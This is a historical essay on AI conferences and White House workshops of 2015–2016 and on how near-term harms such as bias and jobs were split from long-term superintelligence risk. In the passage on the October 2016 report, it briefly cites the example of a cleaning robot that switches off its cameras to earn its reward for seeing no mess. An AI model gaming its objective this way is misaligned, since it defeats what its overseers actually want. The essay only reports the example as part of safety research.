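A month later, LeCun and colleagues at New York University (NYU) held a meeting called The Future of AI, partly funded by the Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy. It opened on 11 January 2016 with a public day, mostly about AI's potential, where executives from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Nvidia spoke. In his highlights for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark wrote that optimism was a recurrent theme but that there was much less agreement about human-level AI. Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, asked the field to make AI benefit the many and not the few. According to Dhar's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt expected AI to help in fields including water purification and synthetic food.

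The rest of the meeting was closed and ran under the Chatham House Rule. Lawrence (2016), in *AI and ML Futures 4*, counts two closed days, but Dhar says the whole event lasted only two days. Economists, philosophers and psychologists joined the computer scientists to discuss AI's effects on society, with talks on productivity, law and value systems. Speakers in the last session, on "AI safety", included Russell, Bostrom and the computer scientist Michael Littman. Lawrence found the name emotive because people don't normally worry about the safety of things that aren't dangerous.

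The organisers divided this meeting by audience as well as by date. Lawrence defends meeting in private, arguing that people need to be able to play devil's advocate without the press reporting it. But an outsider who wanted to know whether AI experts took unemployment or extinction seriously would have heard mainly from the optimists.

Lawrence complains that data "was almost never mentioned in the meeting", even though every recent advance in AI came from machine learning, which depends on data. NYU's Center for Data Science hosted the meeting, so ignorance can't have been the reason. He suggests that the organisers framed the discussion around the wider public debate, where people mainly fear losing their jobs to robots in the near term and losing the earth to them in the longer term.

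If he is right, the near-term and long-term sessions had more in common than their time frames suggest, because both were about machines replacing people. Bias and privacy harms come from how institutions gather and use data, and they can occur without anyone being replaced. A programme built around robots could therefore easily leave them out of both kinds of session. This would help explain why the organisers of so many mixed programmes included economists but hardly any bias researchers.

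Lawrence flew straight from New York to London for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, which looked only five to ten years ahead and featured data prominently. The contrast struck him, but he called both kinds of event "vital". He also admitted that his field's response to the futures debate, including his own, had ranged from incredulity to ridicule, and he wanted that to change. He was irritated by an omission and responded by asking for more such discussion.

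### Three other ways to divide a programme

On 19 February 2016, Tegmark, the physicist Marin Soljačić, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain held a one-day workshop at Harvard Law School, with separate sessions on labour, algorithms in the law, autonomous weapons and human-level AI. *Computers Gone Wild* (Bates, 2016) lists 22 participants, few enough to discuss all four subjects as one group.

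Bias now had a proper place on the programme. Participants discussed algorithms that help to decide bail and parole, and why removing race from the data may not remove the bias, since other data can reveal a person's race. Someone asked what would happen if wealthy districts refused to use the algorithm, so that it was used only on the poor. Others answered that human judges are biased too, and that a consistent algorithm might be an improvement.

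Human-level AI still came last, but the subjects overlapped. In the weapons session, the group discussed whether autonomous weapons were worrying because they might become "too smart" or because they were "too stupid" to obey the laws of war. In the final session, someone pointed out that existing systems can also be dangerous once released. Another suggestion was to apply some of the recommendations for controlling human-level AI to existing systems. Bates does not say who suggested this or whether anyone took it up, but such a proposal is harder to think of when a programme separates near-term from long-term topics.

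A workshop in Phoenix six days earlier, at the main American AI conference, named its sessions after the two communities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) gives a tentative schedule with "AI and Ethics" before lunch and "AI & Safety" after it. The labels fitted the speakers poorly. Roman Yampolskiy's classification of routes to dangerous AI came under ethics, while Vincent Conitzer's talk on building ethics into AI came under safety, probably because the afternoon was largely for projects the institute had funded. No title in either session mentions discrimination or jobs.

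In October 2016, NYU philosophers held a conference on the ethics of AI. According to the announcement, PhilEvents' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Friday would deal mainly with "relatively short-term issues" and Saturday with "relatively long-term issues". NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead divided the issues into three periods: existing systems, which raise questions of privacy and bias; near-future systems, such as autonomous cars and weapons; and human-level AI, which might deserve moral consideration.

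The final programme from NYU (2016) followed neither scheme closely. Friday was supposed to be the short-term day, but its first speaker, Bostrom, discussed governing the development of general AI, and LeCun's talk that morning was called "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" A two-hour session on Saturday covered the moral status of machines. No session was about jobs, and no abstract was about algorithmic discrimination, although the organisers had given bias as a leading example of problems with existing systems.

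In Scientific American's *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?*, the journalist John Horgan mentions Wendell Wallach's worry that AI systems will reflect the biases of the engineers who build them. Horgan found the talk of superintelligence too hypothetical to take seriously. He preferred to worry about the conflict between ordinary citizens and the companies and agencies developing AI "right now". His complaint was mostly about who holds power, but he put part of it in terms of time, as the conference organisers had.

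### The date of a capability and the date of its impact

By the end of the decade "near-term" and "long-term" were names for two groups of people as well as two sets of problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that researchers were leaning on the labels too heavily. They found that writers used them for at least four things, all of them matters of degree:

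- Capabilities, or how advanced the AI system is.
- Impacts, or how far in the future its effects on society occur.
- Certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem.
- Extremity, or whether to give priority to harms that could be very large.

Only the first two are about time, and separating them is the paper's most useful step. An existing system can have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether current algorithms could make some inequalities irreversible or permanently change what people expect of privacy. They suspect researchers neglected such questions because the questions fit neither label.

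Subjects from the 2015 and 2016 programmes give a rough test.

| Subject | Session | Capability needed | When the impact falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable when a self-driving car crashes | Near-term (Montreal) | Existing or imminent | At once |
| Whether poor countries can still grow rich through cheap manufacturing | Labour (Harvard) | Existing or imminent | Over decades |
| Why nobody can write down exactly what an AI system should do | Long-term (Montreal) | Any | From now on |
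| How to contain a superintelligent system | Long-term (Montreal) | Far beyond anything existing | Probably far off |

The ordinary labels fit the first and last rows but not the middle two, which cover the subjects on which an economist, a bias researcher and a safety researcher might most easily have worked together.

The other two dimensions help explain the quarrel over human-level AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom in 2016 by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. The real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today. Ng similarly objected in Montreal that nobody could know enough about such distant machines to work on them productively. This was a point about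 certainty, though the title of his panel was about "when".

Better labels would not have put bias on NYU's October programme, because the organisers already had a category for it and scheduled no talk on it. Differences in priority can also come from values as well as confusion. Someone who believes that the worst-off should come first has a reason to work on discrimination regardless of when superintelligence might arrive, and Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that a chart of capabilities and impacts cannot show this.

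They also warn that the two labels risk "fuelling conflict", but their paper is conceptual and they don't measure whether that happened. The timing is compatible with the conferences playing a part, because the works the paper cites for a divide between two communities date from 2018 and 2019, a few years after these programmes. But newspapers were already sorting AI's dangers by how soon they might occur in 2014, so the organisers probably reinforced an existing habit.

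Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that conferences give researchers a place to debate their fundamental disagreements. The published programmes from Montreal, Phoenix, Harvard and NYU's October conference have sessions on what to do about jobs, weapons, courts and superintelligence, but none on which of these should take priority.

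## The White House workshops of 2016, which gave each subject its own meeting

On 3 May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, announced a series of public workshops on AI. The conferences in Puerto Rico and Montreal had covered jobs, law and superintelligence in one programme. OSTP instead held separate meetings on law, public benefits, safety and social effects, each in a different city with different hosts. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer who made the announcement, had spoken at the Montreal fairness workshop in 2014.

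| Date | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
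| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The official count is five workshops, but some sources give four. Felten's announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), promised four. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a call for public comments, still gave that number on 27 June, four days after the Palo Alto event. The AI Now Institute, which grew out of the New York meeting, also counts four. But in September Felten and Lyons (2016) wrote of "five events across the country", and the National Science and Technology Council's October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists all five with dates and hosts. Some sources may have left out the Palo Alto workshop because it was part of a summit for entrepreneurs.

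More than 2,000 people attended the five meetings in person. None of the meetings was about extinction or had bias in its title. One day was devoted entirely to reliability, which had not had a session in Puerto Rico.

### Priorities in Seattle and Washington

People still ranked the subjects when each had its own meeting. The mixed programmes had left open which concerns should come first. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who disputed Bostrom's arguments that year, opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that people should concentrate on issues like jobs and privacy, since there would be ample time to deal with general AI later. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that this view set the tone for the day and names nobody on stage who disagreed.

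In response to a question from the audience, Etzioni said he expected software to behave in more unexpected ways as it became more complex, which is a large part of what safety researchers worry about. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, was conciliatory, arguing that many near-term problems also need solving before general AI arrives. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics officer at the AI company Lucid, gave her an example. Citizens already need to know how a machine reached a decision that affects their rights, and solving that problem now would make later systems clearer too.

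Most of the talks in Washington were about useful applications, but bias was also a major concern. Two White House officials, Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann, described the trouble they had with inadvertently biased programs in criminal justice. Tom Dietterich, who had sat on all three panels in Montreal, explained the problem by comparing police to volunteer bird watchers. Bird watchers go where they expect to find birds, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both collect biased data. A researcher can model where the observers tend to go and correct for it, but only if they sometimes go elsewhere.

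### Safety without superintelligence in Pittsburgh

Three weeks later Dietterich spoke again, this time on safety. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers held the Pittsburgh workshop because many technical leaders saw doubts about safety as the main limit on using AI. The organisers' example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) announced 17 technical experts from government, industry and universities.

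Carnegie Mellon University hosted two meetings. Its *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the 17 experts at the public workshop held with the White House on 28 June, none of them under the name of an organisation concerned with existential risk. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke at the university's own technical workshop the day before, as did Dario Amodei of Google Brain and Claire Le Goues, a software researcher at Carnegie Mellon. The people who spoke most directly about long-term risk therefore did so at the preparatory workshop.

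The fullest account of both days is a set of notes by an attendee who worried about superintelligence. The attendee selected what was relevant to that subject and warned that the notes make it seem more prominent than it was. Most talks were about verification and avoiding accidents with systems whose failure could hurt someone, such as cars and medical software.

Several speakers addressed the limits of verification. Sarah Loos of Google said that proving a system safe can take enormous computing power, because the number of possible behaviours multiplies as parts and situations are added. Dietterich distinguished errors within a system's model of the world from events that the model leaves out. A proof doesn't help with events outside the model, as Russell and colleagues had pointed out in 2015. Dietterich suggested running several different models in parallel, and defining a concept in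 more than one way so that comparing the definitions can reveal a mistake in one of them. He also favoured creative searches for flaws, which can find dangers but can't show that none remain.

Felten, the official behind the series, thought that neither a robot apocalypse nor mass unemployment was likely, though these two fears had taken up most of the mixed programmes. According to the notes, most people there agreed with him about superintelligence. They feared instead that an accident would alarm the public, funding would dry up and the benefits of AI would be lost. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, thought this could happen within one or two years. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europe had largely rejected after a public backlash.

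These speakers also wanted to prevent injuries, and military and medical users had practical reasons to want reliable machines. But to someone whose main fear is a backlash from a panicked public, colleagues like Mallah who warn of extinction are part of the problem. Hyland had noticed a similar motive of "self preservation" in Montreal, but Bostrom was on the evening panel there and could respond.

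Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the elephant in the room, to some amusement, and urged scientists to engage with the experts who feared it. Le Goues wanted people to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Mallah, presenting what he called medium-term safety, argued that even a slight mismatch between a machine's values and people's could end very badly, because the quantities that a learning system adjusts don't correspond neatly to what people care about.

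The audience was quiet and polite while Mallah spoke. The writer sensed that some people had associated him with superintelligence and stopped listening, and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed. This is weak evidence of hostility, because the writer talked to about a dozen people from outside the existential risk organisations, in a room of 70 to 100, and admitted not knowing what most of the audience thought. Tom Mitchell, the next speaker, even credited Mallah with the point that ordinary testing before release does not work for systems that keep learning.

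Amodei had more success with similar material. He and his colleagues had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and he too talked about badly chosen objectives and systems that exploit them. But he thought the public paid too much attention to general AI. He described long-term concerns as extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly, and that the best approach was to work on the safety of current systems. The writer of the notes thought the paper essentially repeated work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in different words, and that mainstream researchers had received it better. If so, mainstream researchers objected less to the technical problems than to the scenario that came with them.

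Bias came up in Pittsburgh as well. Someone asked the panel about the fact that mostly white people in the United States and Britain were deciding the ethics of AI. Moore had no direct answer, but said that society, regulators, manufacturers and human rights organisations would have to decide together. Nobody on that panel worked mainly on discrimination. Anupam Datta, who had co-written a paper on testing opaque algorithms by varying individual facts about a person, spoke the next day.

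### Five to ten years in New York

The last workshop, AI Now, covered the near-term effects of AI on society and the economy. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, chaired it, and both companies supported the event. A hundred experts received background papers in advance, spent the day in a closed workshop, and then joined a free public session in the evening.

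The four themes were social inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. The May announcement had also included financial markets. Crawford and Whittaker limited the discussion to the next five to ten years, the same horizon that Lawrence had welcomed at the Royal Society that January. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) reports their reasons, which were that people would make crucial decisions about AI in that period and that society was already coming to depend on it. Crawford called the themes "the structural issues of the present" and asked who would benefit from the systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks.

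The argument for the ten-year limit is about when people will make the decisions, whose effects could last much longer, and someone can accept it while believing that later dangers are real. Still, the limit excluded superintelligence for anyone who expected it to take decades, and nobody had to defend leaving it out. CIPR, a research centre in Wisconsin whose director was a guest, understood the aim as building bridges between communities, which it listed as industry, universities and civil society.

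Latanya Sweeney, whose study of arrest-record ads had been ignored at the Puerto Rico conference, was on stage this time. She wanted algorithms to be open to testing and inspection, perhaps with something like a warranty, and said that Google had declined to change its system when she raised the problem. GeekWire also reports an exchange with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had described the independent review and strict British privacy law governing his company's hospital work. Sweeney told him, with a hint of sarcasm, that he could start much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data". The sharpest disagreement the reporter noted was thus between a bias researcher and a technology company, and did not involve the safety community.

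Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, gave a speech on jobs, "Is This Time Different?", at a symposium on inequality. He said the past decade had brought substantial innovation in AI and robotics, but that raising productivity would require a much faster pace. His biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". His council's own analysis was less optimistic, suggesting that automation would hit lower-wage jobs hardest and might widen the gap between workers with more and less education. The two positions are compatible, since a country can have too little productivity growth and still distribute the gains badly.

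The symposium became an annual event, and its chairs, Crawford and Whittaker, founded and led a permanent organisation, the AI Now Institute at New York University. The institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) describes it as an interdisciplinary research institute and the first university centre devoted to AI's social significance. More than 1,000 people registered for that year's symposium, according to the institute.

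The subject matter shifted as the organisation grew. The report on the 2016 meeting had followed the meeting's four themes and ended with recommendations. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) kept labour as a main heading, dropped healthcare, and added separate headings for bias and rights. One of its two editors was Solon Barocas, who had organised the one-day fairness workshop with Hardt alongside a machine learning conference in Montreal in 2014. The workshop group could now write for a colleague's institute.

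### One chapter for fairness and safety

The government published its conclusions on 12 October 2016, in a report by a National Science and Technology Council subcommittee that Felten co-chaired. The report reunited some of the subjects that the workshops had separated. It covers fairness and safety in the same chapter, on the grounds that they are related "at a technical level". In both, engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies other people's confidence.

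The chapter's demand that AI be fair and accountable came from the meetings in Seattle, New York and Washington, DC. Speakers there had often cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a tool that some judges used to predict reoffending. The tool appeared to be biased against black defendants. One speaker compared such tools to government agencies, which have delegated powers but must work within limits and under oversight. Many of the examples of public benefit, from traffic lights to the tracking of whales and turtles, also came from the Washington meeting. The chapter does not explicitly draw on the Palo Alto meeting.

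An example borrowed from Hardt shows how bias can arise without prejudice. Suppose a website trains a program to spot false names. The program may learn that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably invented, and across the whole population that may be a good rule. But a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that appear only once, so the program will wrongly reject more of its members. This happens even if the developers mean well and the data represent the population accurately.

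The White House report then turns to Moore's advice from the safety workshop in Pittsburgh. He argued that, since nobody can fully understand a complex AI system, the best protection is to list the bad outcomes that could occur and build specialised tests for each. The report applied this to a program that had scored well on photographs overall but captioned some photographs of dark-skinned people with the word "gorilla". Testing how it labelled faces in particular might have caught the error. The report thus applied a method from the safety workshop to racial bias. It also recommended that federal agencies use "verification and validation" to check the fairness of systems that make decisions about people. Russell and colleagues had set out both ideas in 2015 without connecting them.

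The rest of the material from Pittsburgh concerns engineering. The White House report quotes five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, all illustrated with a cleaning robot. For instance, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its cameras. The report also recommends that AI researchers work with safety engineers, as builders of aircraft and power plants had long done. It uses Furman's speech mainly to argue for research funding. A separate study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed in December and covered jobs.

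*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. It recommended dealing with today's problems in security, privacy and safety, and investing in research on more capable systems and how to manage them. If that is right, the ethics and safety communities have little reason to disagree about federal policy for that period.

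The argument depends on whether practice with present systems prepares anyone for much more capable ones. Andrew Critch of MIRI gave a reason for doubt in one of the 161 replies to OSTP's request for comments. He wrote that building something and seeing what happens is useful in machine learning today, but is no way to approach superintelligent machines. He wanted researchers to start on a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test. Moore's list of tests is no substitute for that theory if the first serious failure leaves no chance to correct it. For biased captions, however, testing and correction are a sensible plan, and the main question is whom the errors harm in the meantime.

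MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* nevertheless calls the outcome "very promising", chiefly because the government recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI quoted the sentence about little impact on current policy in full and did not object to it. It was presumably comparing the report with a less favourable one it might have got. The Association for the Advancement of AI had told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence, though it had also asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering.

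Computing researchers had interests other than fairness and safety. In *White House OSTP Report*, written for one of the hosts of the Washington workshop, Wright and Hager (2016) highlighted five recommendations, including open data and more basic research, but none from the chapter on fairness and safety. Crawford and Whittaker seem to have published no comparable review, though Crawford wrote newspaper and journal articles that year about dangers she thought others were neglecting.

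### Separate meetings compared with mixed ones

The separate meetings did not obviously have less friction between the two communities, as they should have if mixed programmes caused it. Etzioni's opening in Seattle and the laughter in Pittsburgh were at least as dismissive as anything attendees reported from Montreal, where Ng had to defend his scepticism in front of Legg and Bostrom. It is easier to dismiss a concern when hardly anyone in the room holds it. New York seems to have had less of this friction, but mostly because that concern was not on the programme.

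Contact across subjects probably fell, though a few people went to more than one meeting. Crawford spoke in Seattle before New York, and Dietterich and Horvitz spoke in both Washington and Pittsburgh. Felten is the only Pittsburgh speaker named in the accounts of New York, but those accounts name only a handful of the hundred experts. The best connection between bias and safety came afterwards, when Felten's subcommittee wrote the October report. Officials who had heard both sides made that connection, and the researchers did not have to agree on anything or even meet.

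The AI Now Institute is the best evidence that separate meetings strengthen separate institutions. Crawford and Whittaker could choose their own themes and guests, and they gained an audience, a report and a name from the workshop. But all five workshops were separate, and only New York's is known to have grown into an institute, so its founders and their backers must have contributed much to that result. Mixed meetings could build separate institutions too. Bostrom's centre, for example, had received a grant after the mixed meeting in Puerto Rico.

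The comparison is weak because none of the five White House workshops was mixed, and they differed in subject, hosts and guests all at once. They were also meant to advise a government, while the earlier conferences were meant to shape a research field. The accounts are also hard to compare because the Future of Life Institute's staff, who wrote much of what survives about Montreal, had reason to notice agreement, while the note-taker in Pittsburgh felt outnumbered and was watching for slights.

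Dietterich, Horvitz and Michael Littman, who spoke in Pittsburgh on 28 June, had all been involved in earlier joint events, so any effect those events had on people's attitudes had already begun. ProPublica also published its investigation on 23 May, the day before the Seattle workshop, so bias might have dominated the discussions that summer however OSTP had arranged them.

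## The argument that extinction risk distracts from present harm

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on different panels in Montreal in December 2015. Two months later they shared a panel on jobs at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, moderated. The other panellists were Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist with a grant for a summit on the future of work. Max Tegmark joined partway through, jumping on stage when Vardi asked him to help answer a question, according to TechRepublic's *High-powered panel tackles the big question*.

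As in Montreal, the people most worried about extinction were the most relaxed about unemployment. Bostrom suggested that people might strive for things outside the economic system, and Tegmark wondered whether to let go of "the obsession that we all need jobs". Vardi was the most pessimistic, calling the idea that new jobs will appear for humans "a vacuous promise". Brynjolfsson cited a McKinsey study which found that automation affected part of 60% of jobs but completely took over only 5%. Etzioni objected to treating AI and technology as the same thing.

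Bostrom also gave a talk on superintelligence, which annoyed part of the audience. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) called him the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others urged open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. Vardi said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately discussing how to abuse it. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. On the jobs panel, Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that Bostrom's talk contained no data, though he granted that this was inherent in the problem.

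A sceptic, then, brought superintelligence into the discussion of jobs. People in Conitzer's account complained about Bostrom's evidence and about the field's reputation, but nobody complained that he was taking attention away from jobs or bias. Conitzer, who held a Future of Life Institute grant, traces these complaints to the field's history. Early AI researchers promised too much and lost their funding, more than once, and their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype.

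Conitzer also mentions a worry about money. During the Phoenix conference, the American Association for the Advancement of Science was also meeting, and it too had a mixed session, *Emergence of Intelligent Machines*, on ethics, employment, safety and superhuman intelligence. Someone at that meeting called for 10% of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer expected the proposal to irritate AI researchers, whose funding was already tight. But in this case the money would have come out of technical research, and bias researchers could have gained from it.

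### What the critics wrote

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of Baidu, was the earliest of the well-known critics. In an early 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He worried more about jobs. His argument was about what research can achieve, and it doesn't imply that people who do such research harm anyone. In March 2016 Ng told a conference that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

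Ng went further in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, where he wrote that such fears were already leading policymakers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom". He gave no example of a misallocated budget. In March 2017 he told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job displacement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He had been milder in Montreal, where he sat beside safety researchers and, according to Conn, welcomed other people's work on the subject.

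In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford (2016) wrote that warnings about superintelligence from people like Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination at work and in the courts. The article appeared in the New York Times in late June, less than two weeks before the AI Now symposium that she co-chaired. It ended by saying that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom an artificial apex predator was perhaps the biggest threat, while people who already faced bias were already experiencing the threats from AI.

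Crawford names no conference, so it isn't clear which ones she had in mind. Her description fits the Puerto Rico guest list, which included nobody who studied algorithmic discrimination, but it fits the programme less well, since half of the hours went to economics and law. A month before her article came out, she had spoken at the White House workshop in Seattle, where Etzioni opened the day by putting jobs and privacy ahead of general AI.

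Etzioni then sought the data he had lacked in Phoenix. In March 2016, a month after the panel, AAAI sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers in the field. Its only question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Judging by the timing, the encounter in Phoenix may have prompted the survey.

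*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) replied that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about threats. Bostrom had asked about them in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Russell had taken Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni took that answer to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted Russell among the unworried.

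Dafoe and Russell also accused Etzioni of distracting readers from the core of Bostrom's argument, so both sides had now accused someone of distraction. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted. Etzioni and Tegmark later gave a joint radio interview, KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?*, which introduced both as optimists.

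In October 2016 Crawford joined Ryan Calo, the law professor who had spoken in Puerto Rico, to write an article for Nature. The line above the text says that fears about the future of AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The article itself is more moderate and never uses the word "distract" again. Crawford and Calo (2016) say that hospitals and courts already use AI, but that nobody has an agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. They discuss three existing responses:

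- Companies comply with rules and fix problems after the public complains.
- Designers try to build the values of likely users into a product.
- Commentators use thought experiments, both about superintelligence and about whom a driverless car should hit.

Crawford and Calo call all three valuable but insufficient. They propose a "social-systems analysis" that would look at everyone a system affects, from its conception to its regulation. In one of their examples, a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications wrongly advised sending patients with asthma home. The hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the data as needing further care. To find the error, someone had to know the hospital's rules as well as the program.

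This is a good argument for funding social research, but it doesn't show that anybody neglected the asthma problem because of concern about superintelligence. Crawford and Calo say that hypothetical situations "dominated the public debate", but the line above the article is about researchers, not the public. They also blame people who reject the idea of a technological singularity, many of whom, they write, support putting relatively untested AI into social institutions. And they classify Google's proposed "red button" for interrupting an AI system as a company's response to pressure, though Stuart Armstrong, one of the cited paper's two authors, worked at Bostrom's institute.

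A year later, Calo (2017) made the most careful statement of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a guide for policymakers. The guide covers justice, weapons, safety, privacy and jobs before turning to what Calo calls the AI apocalypse. He argues that devoting "disproportionate" attention and resources to it could distract policymakers from immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects. He grants that any risk to humanity would merit some thought and debate. But he sees nothing in the field that points towards even the full intelligence of "a lower mammal", and his case that the attention is disproportionate depends on there being no path to human-level machines. Progress since then has made that premise much weaker.

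| Text | Present concern | Reference to conferences or workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, interviews and posts, 2015 to 2017 | Job losses | None |
| Crawford, June 2016 | Discrimination and inequality | "A multitude of conferences", none named |
| Etzioni's survey, March 2016 | None in the question | None in the question |
| Crawford and Calo, October 2016 | Effects of AI in hospitals, courts and policing | The White House workshops, which they helped to organise |
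| Calo, 2017 | A wide range of legal and social problems | None where he makes the argument |

People who made the distraction argument mostly didn't cite joint events, which suggests that those events didn't cause it. Ng made his remark about Mars only a month or so after the Puerto Rico conference, but he was answering a question about Musk and Hawking, and this was months before he sat on the panels in Montreal. Crawford and Calo cite workshops that covered each subject separately. Only Crawford, in her newspaper article, complains about conferences in general, and she treats them as a symptom of the warnings about extinction risk.

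The critics also came from different communities. Ng and Etzioni ran AI laboratories, and the real problems they cited were jobs and, in Etzioni's case, privacy. Crawford and Calo studied how AI systems affect people, and were as worried about over-confident engineers as about Bostrom. In 2016 the dispute over distraction was as much between mainstream AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence as between AI ethics and AI safety.

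### Attention, money and political will

The critics moved freely between three claims that need different evidence. The claim about attention needs evidence that researchers, journalists or the public took less interest in present harms than they would have without the talk of extinction. It isn't enough to show that extinction got more headlines. Growing interest in present harms wouldn't disprove the claim either, since that interest might otherwise have grown faster.

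In January 2017, Brynjolfsson (2017) showed a slide listing what was new in the economics of AI since the 2015 conference: two White House reports, the White House workshops, 35 research projects at his own institute and a growing set of papers. Crawford and Calo pointed to another meeting of the fairness workshop as a promising sign. So work on jobs and bias was expanding during the two years when extinction received the most new publicity. This limited evidence makes severe distraction unlikely, but we have no comparison that would rule out mild distraction.

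To show that concern about extinction diverted money, someone would have to find a funder who would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. Musk's $10 million doesn't look like such a case. He was already worried about superintelligence when he gave it, and nothing suggests that he considered funding research on biased advertising instead. His money also paid for some work on present concerns, including Vardi's summit on jobs. Diversion is more plausible with public agencies and universities, because their fixed budgets force them to refuse some applicants in order to fund others. The best evidence would be their rejected applications, which are usually confidential.

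To show that concern about extinction risk uses up political will, meaning officials' time and willingness to act, a critic would need to show that a government delayed or weakened a rule on, say, credit scoring because it was busy with superintelligence. The US government's record in 2016 suggests otherwise. In its October report, it said that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, and it recommended checking automated decisions for fairness. Crawford and Calo published their article in the same week and discussed the workshops behind the report, but did not mention that conclusion. Etzioni did notice it, and wrote that the report had partly allayed his worry about how the media presented Bostrom's work.

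Later versions of the argument are mostly about political will. A Brookings article, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, welcomed policymakers' shift away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, on the grounds that resources were increasingly limited. Calo added in Undark that talk of annihilation raises the status of the people closest to AI and suggests rules they would find easy to follow. This mechanism differs from the one in his 2017 guide, since companies could benefit from such talk even if attention and budgets were unlimited.

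### Three replies

One reply, which Häggström's model already allows for, is that total concern about AI can grow. For example, a regulator created to deal with runaway AI will have staff who can also examine biased systems. The title of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* sums up this position. The reply is strongest for public attention, which can expand, and weakest for a conference timetable, where an hour on superintelligence leaves an hour less for everything else.

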